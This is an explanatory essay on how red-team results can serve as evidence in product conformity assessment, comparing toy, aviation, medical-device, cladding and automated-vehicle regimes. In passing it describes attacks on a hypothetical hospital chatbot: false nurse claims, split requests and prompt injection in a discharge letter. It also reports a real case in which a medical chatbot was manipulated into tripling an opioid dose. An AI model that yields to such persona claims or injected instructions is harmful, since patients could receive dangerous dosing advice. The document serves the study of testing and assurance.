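# Can adversarial test results support a safety claim in conformity assessment?

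## Conformity assessment, adversarial testing and what each can show

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets specified requirements. Governments use it mainly for safety. In the European Union, for example, a toy or a machine may go on sale only after its maker or an independent body has shown that it complies with the law. In adversarial testing, which AI developers usually call red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail and use what they have learned so far to choose their next attempt.

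AI developers already use adversarial testing to argue that a model is fit for release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), their safety frameworks commonly call for an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, or for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Red teaming often informs that work. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) explains that the Act takes conformity assessment from product law and applies it to high-risk AI systems. Records of attempts to break a system may therefore become evidence in a procedure developed for ordinary goods.

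### How a toy reaches the shop

A wooden truck with removable wheels, made for two-year-olds, falls under the Toy Safety Directive, Directive 2009/48/EC, as consolidated in December 2022 (European Union, 2022). A new regulation will replace the directive on 1 August 2030, according to Bureau Veritas' *EU Toy Safety Regulation 2025/2509 Published* (2025).

The process starts from a legal requirement. Toys for children under 36 months, and any parts that come off them, must have dimensions that prevent a child from swallowing or inhaling them. More generally, a toy must not endanger anyone's health or safety when children use it as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". A requirement this general is hard to test against, so a laboratory needs a technical standard, a document that turns the requirement into sizes, forces and test procedures.

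Once the EU publishes the reference of a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a toy conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies only to those requirements, and a member state or the European Commission can formally object that the standard does not satisfy them.

Before the truck goes on sale, its maker must analyse the hazards it may present (chemical, mechanical, flammability and so on) and how far children could be exposed to them. If the maker has applied harmonised standards that cover every relevant safety requirement, it assesses the truck itself, under a procedure called internal production control. If no such standards exist, or the maker has applied them only in part, or the EU has published one with a restriction, the truck must go to a notified body, an organisation that a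 member state has designated to carry out third-party assessment. A maker can also choose this route if it thinks the toy needs outside verification.

The notified body reviews the hazard analysis, examines the toy and issues a certificate that lists the tests it performed. To keep these bodies impartial, the European Union's directive bars them from designing, making, selling or using the toys they assess (beyond what their own work needs) and from offering consultancy that could compromise their judgement. Managers' pay may not depend on how many assessments the body does or on their results.

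On both routes, the maker compiles a technical file of evidence that the toy complies. It then takes legal responsibility by drawing up a declaration of conformity, and puts the CE marking on the truck or its packaging. A parent cannot tell from the marking whether anyone outside the company examined the toy.

Market surveillance covers the time after sale. National authorities can demand the technical file and, if the maker does not meet its documentation duties, make it pay for a test by a notified body. If they find that the toy truck breaks the rules, they can require a fix, a withdrawal or a recall. If the company does not act and an authority has to step in, the authority must also report whether the toy failed the requirements or the harmonised standard had shortcomings. The drafters evidently expected that a toy could pass every test in the standard and still be dangerous.

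The replacement law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), keeps a general safety requirement because some toys, now or in the future, might have hazards that no particular rule addresses. According to its preamble, many non-compliant and unsafe toys remain on the EU market. So even for toys, conformity assessment falls well short of proving that a product is safe. It provides documented evidence that a product meets stated requirements, with a named party responsible and an authority that can reopen the matter.

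### Tests with an end and tests without one

Most tests in such a procedure are compliance tests, in which a laboratory checks a listed property by a set method against a set limit. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the *Human Factors Test Suite Version 1.1-1 for the 2005 VVSG revision* for the federal voting-system guidelines. It describes how laboratories should check each usability and accessibility requirement for voting machines. To check for flicker, the tester points a photometer at the screen in a dark room and reads the rate from an oscilloscope. The machine fails if the rate is between 2 and 55 hertz and passes otherwise. To check the warning for blank ballots, the tester feeds in six paper ballots with known correct results. A second laboratory with the same equipment ought to reach the same verdict, and both laboratories know when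 they have finished.

Suppose a hospital wants to offer patients a chatbot that answers questions about their medicines. One requirement is that it must not give dangerous dosing advice. To test compliance, a tester could ask the chatbot 200 fixed questions about maximum doses, compare the answers with the hospital's own dosing tables, and stop after question 200.

An adversarial tester starts with a harmful outcome, such as a chatbot recommending three times the safe dose of an opioid, and looks for any way to produce it. She asks outright, and when the chatbot refuses, she claims to be a nurse. She then splits the request into steps that look harmless one at a time, which sometimes gets harmful outputs past safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Next, she hides an instruction in a discharge letter that the chatbot will read. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues,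 2026) describes this technique, prompt injection, as redirecting the system by placing instructions in content the attacker controls. She uses each refusal to decide what to try next. The process has no natural end point, and in practice she stops when she runs out of money or ideas.

Automation makes this distinction less clear. A program can send thousands of stored attack prompts to a chatbot and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the chatbot fail. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that such methods blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking, and asks under what conditions an attack success rate measures a system's safety. Two laboratories could both run a fixed list of attacks to the end, but they would be testing only resistance to that list, and an attacker can use attacks that are not on it.

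### One failure against any number of passes

In the introduction to its voting test suite, NIST warns that a pass shows only that the system succeeded "under the particular conditions actually tested", whereas a failed test proves that the system does not meet the requirement. This is because a claim such as "The chatbot never gives dangerous dosing advice" covers every message that anyone could send. One dangerous answer disproves the claim, but it remains unproven even after a million harmless exchanges, because an untested message could still produce a dangerous answer.

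For many compliance tests, the gap between test conditions and actual use hardly matters, since a screen that does not flicker in the laboratory will probably not flicker in the polling station either. It matters a great deal when an attacker is looking for it, because the attacker can deliberately choose messages that nobody has tried on the chatbot, and these vastly outnumber the ones that testers have tried.

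*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of a security firm, describes the asymmetry statistically. It compares the hypothesis that a model can produce a given harmful output under some method of asking with the hypothesis that it cannot. If the testing procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1/ε, which is twenty at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. When the output is rare, a run without failures barely changes the odds, however many prompts it contained.

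The ε matters because a failure refutes a claim only if it is a valid failure of that claim. Validity can be contentious, as a case from Utah shows. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reported in March that the red-teaming firm Mindgard had manipulated a medical chatbot from the start-up Doctronic into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin. Mindgard's chief product officer called such targets some of the easiest things he had broken. But his firm had tested Doctronic's public chatbot, while Utah runs the tool inside a state regulatory sandbox.

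Pavelle, a Doctronic representative, replied in MedCity News (2026) that unsafe text in a single session does not authorise a prescription. He added that the Utah pilot bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, renewing controlled substances or changing a treatment plan.

Both sides can be right because they are defending different claims. Mindgard refuted the claim that the public chatbot does not produce dangerous dosing text. The transcript does not refute the claim that the Utah pilot will not authorise a higher opioid dose, because that would take evidence that the pilot's restrictions can fail too. Mindgard's researchers argued that weaknesses in the underlying system could still pose a risk, which is a reasonable worry and a reason to test the pilot itself. Pavelle's account of the restrictions is only the company's own word.

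### Claims with limits

In conformity assessment, a safety claim states that a system's risk is acceptable for a specified use, set of attackers and period. The threat model describes those attackers' goals, access, skill and resources. A hospital might claim, for example, that patients using an ordinary account, with no special technical skill, will get dangerous dosing advice from its system in fewer than 1 percent of attempts over the next six months. Tests that found no failures would be of little use to an assessor if the claim were that a failure can never happen, but few safety claims are that absolute.

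Clean results can support a claim about the rate of harmful answers. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts without a harmful answer put the rate below 0.57 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A single failure does not by itself refute such a claim. When Kaur compares harm rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a clean run of 520 favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. One failure in 520 still favours the lower rate by a factor of about 7, because a system that fails 1 percent of the time would be expected to fail about five times. A clean run is much weaker evidence when harms are rarer. The same 520 clean answers favour a rate of 0.05 percent over 0.1 percent by a factor of only about 1.3.

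These figures assume that the 520 trials are roughly independent, but adversarial trials often aren't. Kaur would count a hundred probes as one trial if an expert based each probe on the previous answer. The figures also apply only to the set of prompts that testers drew from. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit on the harm rate in real use unless someone can justify a link between the two. That link is hard for the hospital to justify, because a patient who finds a phrasing that causes a failure can send it again or post it online, and a failure rate of 1 in 520 then no longer describes what users experience. A bounded claim is easier to support than a universal one, but the hospital has to defend the bounds as well as the number.

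### What a test file can hold

An assessor who opens the hospital's test file may find a failing finding, which is a recorded test in which the system broke a requirement. For example, on attempt 214, the chatbot told a supposed nurse to triple the dose. She may also find a clean result, which is a recorded test that found no failure. The file may also have an absent finding, which is a gap in the record, either because nobody ran the test (perhaps no one attacked the chatbot in Spanish) or because somebody ran it and did not report it.

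Clean results and missing results are easy to confuse because the file shows no failure in either case. Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark for automated red-teaming services, which has 46 attack scenarios across 10 real applications, partly because of this confusion. They note that when a service finds no violation, it is unclear whether the system resisted or the service never tested for the weakness. An attack that fails to arrive, or a run that times out, does not show resistance. If the hospital's testers sent 560 attacks and 40 timed out, the file holds at most 520 clean results, and the other 40 results are missing.

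Test failures also need careful interpretation. Zhou and colleagues point out that an AI agent's statement that it has disclosed private information does not establish a leak. A tester has to check whether the information reached somebody who should not have it. Dangerous text is itself the failure when a chatbot only gives advice, but the order log matters more than the conversation when the chatbot can place a pharmacy order.

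A poorly reported test can be almost as uninformative as one that was never run. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier AI models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. "We observed no dangerous dosing advice" could describe five thousand attempts or a dozen, and an assessor who doesn't know which has very little evidence to evaluate.

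The hospital's assessor has to decide what to do about attempt 214 once the developer has patched it, and about the Spanish-language tests that nobody ran. She also has to decide how much of the relevant range of attacks the testing must cover, by a stated measure. The hardest decision is whether any claim she approves today can apply to attacks that haven't been invented yet, and on what evidence.

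## What happens when a certification test finds a failure

Attempt 214, in which the hospital's chatbot told someone claiming to be a nurse to triple a dose, proves that the system broke its requirement, but the assessor must still decide whether the hospital may use it. She can refuse approval, ask the developer to fix the fault and test again, accept the fault and explain in writing why it is tolerable, or approve the system for narrower uses. If the fault is found after approval, she can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

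Refusal is the simplest outcome. Under the EU's standard procedure for examining a product type, set out in Decision No 768/2008/EC, a notified body must refuse a certificate if the design does not meet the legal requirements, and must give the manufacturer detailed reasons. But complex software nearly always has some known faults, and a regulator that refused every such product would approve very little. Aviation regulators have therefore written detailed guidance on approving aircraft with known faults that have not been fixed.

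### Known faults in certified aircraft

Aircraft makers and their suppliers write a problem report for each fault they find in a system, its software or its electronics. A report that nobody has formally closed by the time of approval becomes an open problem report. The European and US aviation regulators, EASA and the FAA, worked together on guidance for handling these reports, published in EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) and the FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022). Neither document is binding, but a maker that wants to use another method has to persuade the regulator to accept it.

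The maker sorts its open reports into at least four classes. If a report fits more than one, it goes in the most serious.

| Class | The fault | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure, or affect compliance with operating rules | Why the effect on safety is acceptable; otherwise the maker should resolve the fault before approval |
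| Functional | Affects how something works, with little or no effect on safety | What keeps the safety effect minor or absent |
| Process | A departure from the development process that cannot affect safety or function | How far the departure went, and why it cannot have such an effect |
| Life-cycle data | A defect in development data, such as a documentation error | Why it cannot affect safety or function |

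Only a Significant report blocks approval, and only if the maker lacks a sufficient mitigation or justification. An approved aircraft can therefore contain a known fault that might contribute to a catastrophe without mitigation. The maker proposes each report's class and writes the justification. The regulator may help decide what to do about the fault, and can ask for a summary report describing every open fault, the conditions in which it occurs and any restrictions on use.

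This arrangement lets makers classify their own faults, but the guidance limits how leniently they can do it. A supplier may not know how an aircraft maker will install its equipment, so if a fault would be Significant in some installations and Functional in others, the supplier should classify it as Significant. EASA gives the example of a loss of engine thrust, which counts as a minor effect for the engine but may be much worse for the aircraft.

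A maker also cannot excuse a fault by relying on a mitigation that depends on another company, unless it has first validated the mitigation with that company. It cannot classify an incompletely verified requirement as Process either, because nobody yet knows what the missing checks would have found. EASA's guidance points towards one of the two more serious classes instead.

These rules would help the hospital's assessor. Suppose the developer argues that attempt 214 is harmless because a pharmacist checks every dose. Under the aviation standard, the developer would have to confirm with the pharmacy that its staff make this check, including for patients who ask the chatbot about pills they already have at home. If they don't, the hospital could block the chatbot from answering questions about opioid doses, and then test whether the block works.

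If the developer patches the chatbot instead, the failure report is, in aviation's terms, resolved when someone has verified the correction, and closed only after a formal review has confirmed that it works. For Significant and Functional faults, the maker must also identify the technical cause. The developer might train the chatbot to refuse the exact message from attempt 214, and the chatbot would then pass a repeat of that test. But if it failed because it accepts anyone's claim to be a nurse, it may still accept a claim to be a doctor. Developers often can't trace a language model's behaviour to a cause as precisely as an engineer can trace a software bug, so the retest should include new variations on the attack, preferably from a tester who hasn't seen the patch.

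The maker remains responsible after approval. Problems that emerge later go through the same process, and EASA requires the holder of a design approval to report a potential unsafe condition once it becomes aware of one.

### Making developers hand over bad results

An assessor can classify a failure only if she knows about it. Medical-device law addresses this by regulating what the maker puts in its file. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) requires makers to consider both favourable and unfavourable data in their clinical evaluation, which reviews the evidence on a device's safety and performance.

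In the United States, many medical devices reach the market after the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The maker must state that, to the best of its knowledge, everything in the submission is truthful and accurate and no material fact has been omitted. The promise about omissions matters most here, because a submission could report five genuine passes, leave out five failures, and still be accurate in everything it says.

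The FDA's guidance on medical device cybersecurity comes closer to the hospital's problem, because it covers penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a device. The FDA wants the report to describe the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and duration of the work, the methods, and the results. If an outside firm did the testing, the maker should submit the firm's original report. The maker should also assess each finding and explain any decision not to fix a fault or to defer the fix to a later release.

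For the chatbot, this would give the assessor the tester's own account of attempt 214 alongside the developer's response. She would also learn how long the tester spent on the work. She still could not tell from the report whether another firm had tested the chatbot first and found something worse.

### Faults that the maker knows about

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from routers to software. Annex I, which Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025) reproduces, requires products to be put on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" where the maker's cybersecurity risk assessment makes this applicable. The requirement takes effect in December 2027.

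The word "known" could discourage makers from looking for flaws. Imagine two companies with equally insecure baby monitors. One hires skilled attackers for a month and learns that strangers can reach the camera. The other does no serious testing. If the law covered only known flaws, the first company would have to delay its launch to fix the problem, while the second could sell its monitor as it is.

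After a test finds a vulnerability, the maker can still dispute whether it is "exploitable", which the Act defines as something an adversary could effectively use under practical operational conditions. The first company could therefore say that its flaw matters only to an attacker who is already on the family's home network. That might be a sound judgement about risk or an excuse to ship on time. Often the maker decides which it is, because the Act lets makers assess their own products unless the product is on a list of important or critical products. For the riskier class of important products, a third party must always take part.

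Other parts of the Act make it harder for companies to stay unaware of flaws. Makers must test and review their products' security regularly and have a process for outsiders to report flaws. The preamble also supports bug bounties, which are payments for finding flaws. Once an outsider has reported the flaw in the baby monitor, the second company knows about it too. The preamble also encourages member states not to prosecute security researchers, who in some countries risk criminal or civil liability for this work.

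Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The duty also covers severe security incidents. If a company's own testers break into its baby monitor but no attacker has done so, reporting the flaw is voluntary, so regulators may not learn of it until someone has used it against a customer.

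### How certificates survived failed fire tests

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread quickly mainly because the building's cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) examines how three manufacturers tested and sold the panels and insulation. Each manufacturer had failed tests whose results customers never saw.

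In December 2004 the French laboratory CSTB tested Arconic's cladding panels in two forms. Riveted flat panels achieved results consistent with European fire class B. CSTB then tested panels folded into hanging trays called cassettes, but stopped the test after 850 seconds because the panels were releasing more than 400 kilowatts of heat. Arconic dismissed this result as a fluke and, without repeating the test, told the market that the panels were class B in either form.

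To sell the panels for UK housing, Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certification body. Its contract with the BBA required it to disclose any test data it had. In May 2007 the BBA asked for fire data on the standard panel, and Claude Wehrle of Arconic sent only the result for the riveted version. The BBA issued a certificate in January 2008 that covered both riveted and cassette panels without distinguishing their fire performance.

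The Inquiry concluded that Wehrle had deliberately misled the BBA. He declined to give evidence in person, so the Inquiry relied on documents and his written statement. The Inquiry also criticised the BBA, which had a report that limited the class B result to riveted panels. An attentive assessor would have asked for the cassette result even without suspecting that anyone was hiding it.

The BBA had several later chances to find the error. It reviewed the certificate in 2011 and confirmed it on 24 June. Five days later, CSTB told Arconic that it had stopped another cassette test early because of the heat. Arconic didn't pass this on. At the next review, Arconic failed to provide information that the BBA had called essential, and in January 2015 the BBA decided to finish the review using public sources such as Arconic's brochures. It was not BBA practice to suspend a certificate because its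 holder did not answer.

By then Arconic itself no longer believed the class B rating. According to Inside Housing, it re-rated both forms of the panel as class E in January 2014. That April, its UK salesperson sent the old certificate to the team refurbishing Grenfell Tower. The BBA learned of the 2004 cassette test only in November 2018, when it read an expert's report to the Inquiry. It suspended the certificate that month and withdrew it in March 2019.

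Kingspan's record was flawed in a different way. In May 2005, a mock-up wall containing its K15 insulation foam passed the BS 8414 large-scale fire test. The result applies only to the complete wall tested, and Kingspan had used a non-combustible board for the outer layer that builders would not install in practice. It nevertheless used the result to market K15 for tall buildings in general.

In 2006 Kingspan changed the foam's chemistry and put small holes in its foil facing. Four mock-ups with the new foam failed in 2007 and 2008. A Kingspan employee, Ivor Meredith, described the first as a "raging inferno" in a report to his managers. Kingspan kept selling the new foam, relying on the old foam's pass.

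Two of Kingspan's managers told the Inquiry that other parts of the walls might have caused the failures, since BS 8414 tests a whole system. That is reasonable, but by the same reasoning the non-combustible outer board might have caused the pass in 2005, which Kingspan credited to its insulation.

Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, wanted to compete with K15. Before its first BS 8414 test, its staff estimated that a wall with cladding of limited combustibility and standard fire barriers had an 80 percent chance of passing. A wall of this kind failed in February 2014, when the laboratory stopped the test after 26 minutes because flames had risen above the top of the rig.

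For the second attempt, Celotex used thicker cladding and added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards near the temperature sensors whose readings helped decide the result. The wall passed in May. Celotex then concealed the boards from customers. The technician who ran the test at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), an independent laboratory, denied knowing about the boards, but the Inquiry found that he had known.

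Repairing a product and testing it again is a normal part of certification. Celotex, however, had added boards to strengthen the wall around its insulation, and then sold the insulation for walls without them. The pass would have been legitimate evidence for a wall built exactly as tested.

Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* quotes the Inquiry's overall verdict on the manufacturers. The certificate for Arconic's panels also lasted so long because the certifier depended on Arconic to disclose failed tests, and a manufacturer with something to hide is the least likely to do so. CSTB knew about the cassette failure but treated test reports as confidential to its client. The BBA had a contractual right to the same report but no way of knowing that it existed.

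In its final recommendations, the Inquiry proposed that manufacturers give a construction regulator the full testing history of any product they want certified. Certificates would include copies of all supporting test results, and customers could ask manufacturers for the results behind any claim about fire performance. The UK government promised in February 2025 to act on all the recommendations. Disclosing the full testing history is the most valuable of these reforms, because a certificate that included only its supporting results would have left out Arconic's unfavourable ones.

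### What five attempts can hide

A maker that can discard failed test reports may be able to show a genuine pass for a product that usually fails. Suppose a product passes a certain test 30 percent of the time, because materials and test conditions vary slightly. The chance that it fails five tests in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so a maker that pays for five tests has about an 83 percent chance of getting at least one pass.

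Suppose a better product passes 90 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for this one. If each maker runs one test and reports the result, a pass is three times as likely to come from the better product (0.9 divided by 0.3). If each maker is allowed to run five tests and report only a pass, the better product will almost certainly produce one, and the worse product will do so 83 percent of the time. A pass is then only 1.2 times as likely to come from the better product, so the assessor learns very little from it.

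With all five reports, she can learn a great deal. If she finds one pass and four failures, the worse product is about 800 times as likely as the better one to have produced that record:

(0.3 × 0.7⁴) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1⁴) ≈ 800

The maker can reverse the meaning of the evidence by removing four documents, without falsifying anything in the fifth.

The calculation assumes that the product stays the same and that each test is independent of the last, but Celotex learned from its first failure where to strengthen the wall, which raised its chance of passing the next test. A maker that works this way is doing something close to adversarial testing in reverse, because it uses each result to search for conditions in which a weak product passes. The developer of the hospital's chatbot could do the same by running an attack suite on ten versions of the chatbot's safety instructions and reporting only the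 result for the most resistant version. Deploying that version would be sensible engineering, but its score would probably overstate its resistance, since some of its lead over the other nine may be luck. Testing it against a fresh set of attacks would give a fairer estimate.

Certification can allow repeated attempts if the rules for them are set in advance. In the European test that CSTB used on Arconic's panels, the laboratory burns at least three specimens and averages the results. If the average misses the required standard, the laboratory may burn two more, discard the highest and lowest of the five results and use the remaining three. The laboratory accounts for every specimen, and the maker cannot keep testing until the panel passes.

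The EU's type-examination procedure similarly guards against shopping for a lenient assessor by requiring a maker to declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. The declaration does not reveal tests that the maker commissioned privately before it applied, which would be the easiest for it to discard.

### What a complete test record must contain

The hospital's developer has to register each planned test, with a number, date and pass criterion, before the test begins, so that the assessor can see when a result is missing and ask about it. The laboratory or red-teaming firm should also send her its own list of the tests it ran, so that she can compare it with the register. If CSTB had sent the BBA such a list in 2007, someone at the BBA would have seen that a cassette test existed.

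A developer can't register every informal conversation its engineers have with a chatbot. A workable rule is that it must register any test it would want to use as evidence if the system passed. This prevents it from deciding after a failure that the test was only an experiment.

Each entry should identify the system tested, including the model version, its instructions, any filters and the tools it could use. It should also list every difference between that system and the one patients will use. The assessor needs the testers' names and independence, their methods, the time they spent, the number of attempts and the original transcripts. The record should also include any tests that were stopped early and the reason for stopping them. CSTB's abandoned test of Arconic's cassettes could not support a class B rating, but it was the best available evidence of how they would burn.

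For a failure such as attempt 214, the entry should also give the cause, if known, and the severity class. It should then describe either the fix and the retest or the written justification for leaving the fault in place, and name the person who accepted the remaining risk. The developer should keep the original failure in the file after the patch passes. If a patient later gets the same dangerous answer, the hospital will need to know that the fault has returned, and the assessor will have to reconsider every approval that relied on the fix.

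## How regulators treat tests that were not run

Suppose the hospital's assessor finds no Spanish-language attacks in the developer's register. She cannot tell from the gap whether someone judged these tests unnecessary or nobody thought of them. She needs to find out, because product law lets manufacturers skip many tests if they have an accepted reason to expect the results would not change the verdict.

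### Lawful reasons to skip a test

Makers most often skip a test because the harmonised standard does not include it. The wooden toy truck needs to pass only the tests in the standard to gain a presumption of conformity. This works if the committee that wrote the standard foresaw how such a toy could hurt a child.

In the 2000s the European toy standard had no test for small, very strong magnets, which toymakers had begun to use. If a child swallows two of them, they can attract each other through the walls of the bowel and perforate it. Mattel recalled millions of magnetic toys in 2007. In April 2008 the European Commission required warnings on such toys while the standards body revised the standard (Decision 2008/329/EC).

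Under the EU's safeguard procedure for products that turn out to be dangerous, a company may have to take a toy off the market even if it ran every test in the relevant standard. A national authority that restricts or recalls a toy notifies the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure stands and the other states must also act against the toy. If somebody objects, the Commission decides. If the standard is at fault, the Commission can, after a formal objection, withdraw the standard's reference from the Official Journal or keep it with a restriction. Makers can then no longer rely on the standard for the hazard it missed.

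A maker can also argue that a requirement does not apply to its product. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the maker must explain in the technical file why any general safety requirement it leaves out does not apply. A maker of wooden tongue depressors can explain this for electrical safety in a sentence. But the argument depends on an accurate description of the product. If a thermometer maker argued that wireless security requirements did not apply and later added a Bluetooth chip, it would have to reassess that argument, and correct or recall any thermometers that proved unsafe.

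A manufacturer may test only the worst case in a family of similar products. If a company sells bone screws in forty sizes, its laboratory might bend only the longest, thinnest screw, since a shorter, thicker one made of the same steel should withstand more force. This is reasonable if engineers understand what makes the screws fail, but each hazard can have a different worst case. The thinnest screw is the most likely to snap, while the thickest may be the most likely to split the bone.

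The BBA's certificate for Arconic's cladding in effect treated the riveted panels as representative of the cassettes, which burned far worse. When a tested version turns out not to represent the rest of its product family, the certifier should restrict the certificate to the tested versions, and the maker may have to recall the others.

### Code that no test exercised

Choosing a worst case is harder for software, because a fault may lie in code that almost never runs. Aviation regulators therefore accept a standard, DO-178C, under which engineers write tests from the software's requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests ran. This measure, called structural coverage, lets them find code the tests did not run.

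The engineers have to account for any code that the tests missed. If they failed to test a requirement, they add tests for it. If the code does something useful that no requirement covers, they write the requirement and test the code against it. They remove code that has no purpose. Code for an option that this aircraft doesn't have may stay, but the maker must show that it cannot run by accident.

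DO-178C sets its strictest coverage rule, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Where a program combines several yes-or-no conditions into one decision, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes a survey in which many aviation software developers considered the requirement difficult to meet and exorbitantly expensive.

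Consider a simplified rule for ground spoilers, the panels on a wing that rise after landing to press the aircraft onto its wheels. The spoilers deploy if the pilot has armed them and either both main landing-gear legs are compressed or the wheels are spinning. Four tests are enough for full MC/DC:

| Test | Both legs compressed | Wheels spinning | Spoilers armed | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
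| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Deploy |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Stay shut |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Deploy |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Stay shut |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the legs, and their outcomes differ. The same is true of tests 2 and 3 for the wheels, and of tests 1 and 4 for the arming switch.

Testing every combination of three yes-or-no conditions would take eight (2³) tests. LDRA's *MC/DC*, a guide from a company that sells software-testing tools, gives the minimum as n + 1 tests for n conditions, compared with 2ⁿ for every combination. A decision with ten conditions therefore needs at least 11 tests under MC/DC, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

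A mistake can still go undetected in the other 1,013 combinations. The four spoiler tests leave out a normal landing, in which both legs are compressed, the wheels are spinning and the spoilers are armed. Suppose a programmer mistakenly made the spoilers deploy when either the legs are compressed or the wheels are spinning, but not both. The program would pass all four tests with full MC/DC, yet the spoilers would stay shut on a normal landing. A competent team would surely test a normal landing anyway, but MC/DC would not require it.

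Coverage also does not show that the requirements are right. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and a shifting wind. One main leg touched down about nine seconds before the other, and the wheels slid over the water without spinning up. The spoilers and reverse thrust activated late, the aircraft overran the runway, and two people died. The aircraft's logic was more complicated than the rule in the table, but it worked as its designers had specified. Test 2 represents a similar situation, and a laboratory would record the closed spoilers as a pass.

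### Hazards that nobody has listed

Car makers face the Warsaw problem constantly, because an automated car can crash when every part works and the code has no bugs. Its camera might mistake a white lorry for bright sky, for example. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with such weaknesses in a vehicle's intended functions. It divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
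|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car handles a clear road in daylight | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an untried situation that the car would handle | Area 3: an untried situation that would cause a crash |

The maker tries to shrink both hazardous areas. It can improve the camera, or prevent the car from driving itself in low sun. To find unknown hazards, it can drive on public roads, study crashes and vary the conditions in a simulator. When it discovers a hazard, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, where engineers can work on it. Nobody can count what remains in area 3, so the maker has to argue that its search was good enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

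*Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020), a set of slides, includes the argument that if testing covers the known scenarios well enough, one can expect the car to react effectively in the unknown ones. That is plausible when the unknown scenarios are variations on familiar ones. A car that brakes for children running out from behind vans, buses and hedges will probably brake for a child running out from behind an ice-cream stall. The same tests give much less reason to expect that it will respond correctly to a stop sign printed on a T-shirt.

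Regulators have accepted that a list of track tests cannot establish whether an automated driving system is safe. The United Nations' new rules for automated driving require a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which summarised the draft, the maker must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulators audit the maker's analysis of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft would also let regulators demand demonstrations or further tests to substantiate a safety claim.

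The maker of a driverless car has to combine simulation, track tests and road trials, and show that its test environments are credible. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the maker must run an audited safety management system for the life of the product, monitor the cars after sale and fit them with data recorders. An audit or an incident on the road may therefore reveal a missing test.

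Assessors can also choose their own tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an explanation of the draft's rules on confirmatory tests that the European Commission proposed in April 2026. Under this proposal, assessors could draw the tests from claims in the maker's safety case and run them inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the maker designed the system for. A maker that has tuned its car to a published list of tests would find these tests harder to prepare for.

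The UN's vehicle forum approved the rules in June 2026 in two forms, and the binding one is not yet in force. The first is a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States and China can choose to write into their own law. The binding one, UN Regulation No. 185, sets conditions for approvals that participating countries recognise from one another. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, and it would take effect on adoption. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect this in January 2027.

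Governments are already finding gaps in the rules. In working papers from autumn 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain complains that some requirements have no provision for assessing them. Japan is worried about cars in which a single AI model handles the entire driving task, because investigators may struggle to reproduce the model's decisions or find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage AI so that regulators need not devise AI tests for each product. An audit could catch a company that doesn't look for hazards, but it could miss a dangerous flaw in a car built by a diligent company.

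### Who bears the cost of missing evidence

If an untested hazard injures someone, a court may have to decide the case without a test result. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets rules for such cases. It covers products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

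Suppose a patient asks in Spanish about her opioid using the hospital's chatbot, takes three times the safe dose and sues the developer. Normally she must prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the developer does not comply, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective.

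That makes it risky to hide a failed test. But a developer that never tested the chatbot in Spanish has no result to disclose, so the presumption about withheld evidence doesn't help the patient. A company might conclude it is safer not to look for failures, as with known vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act.

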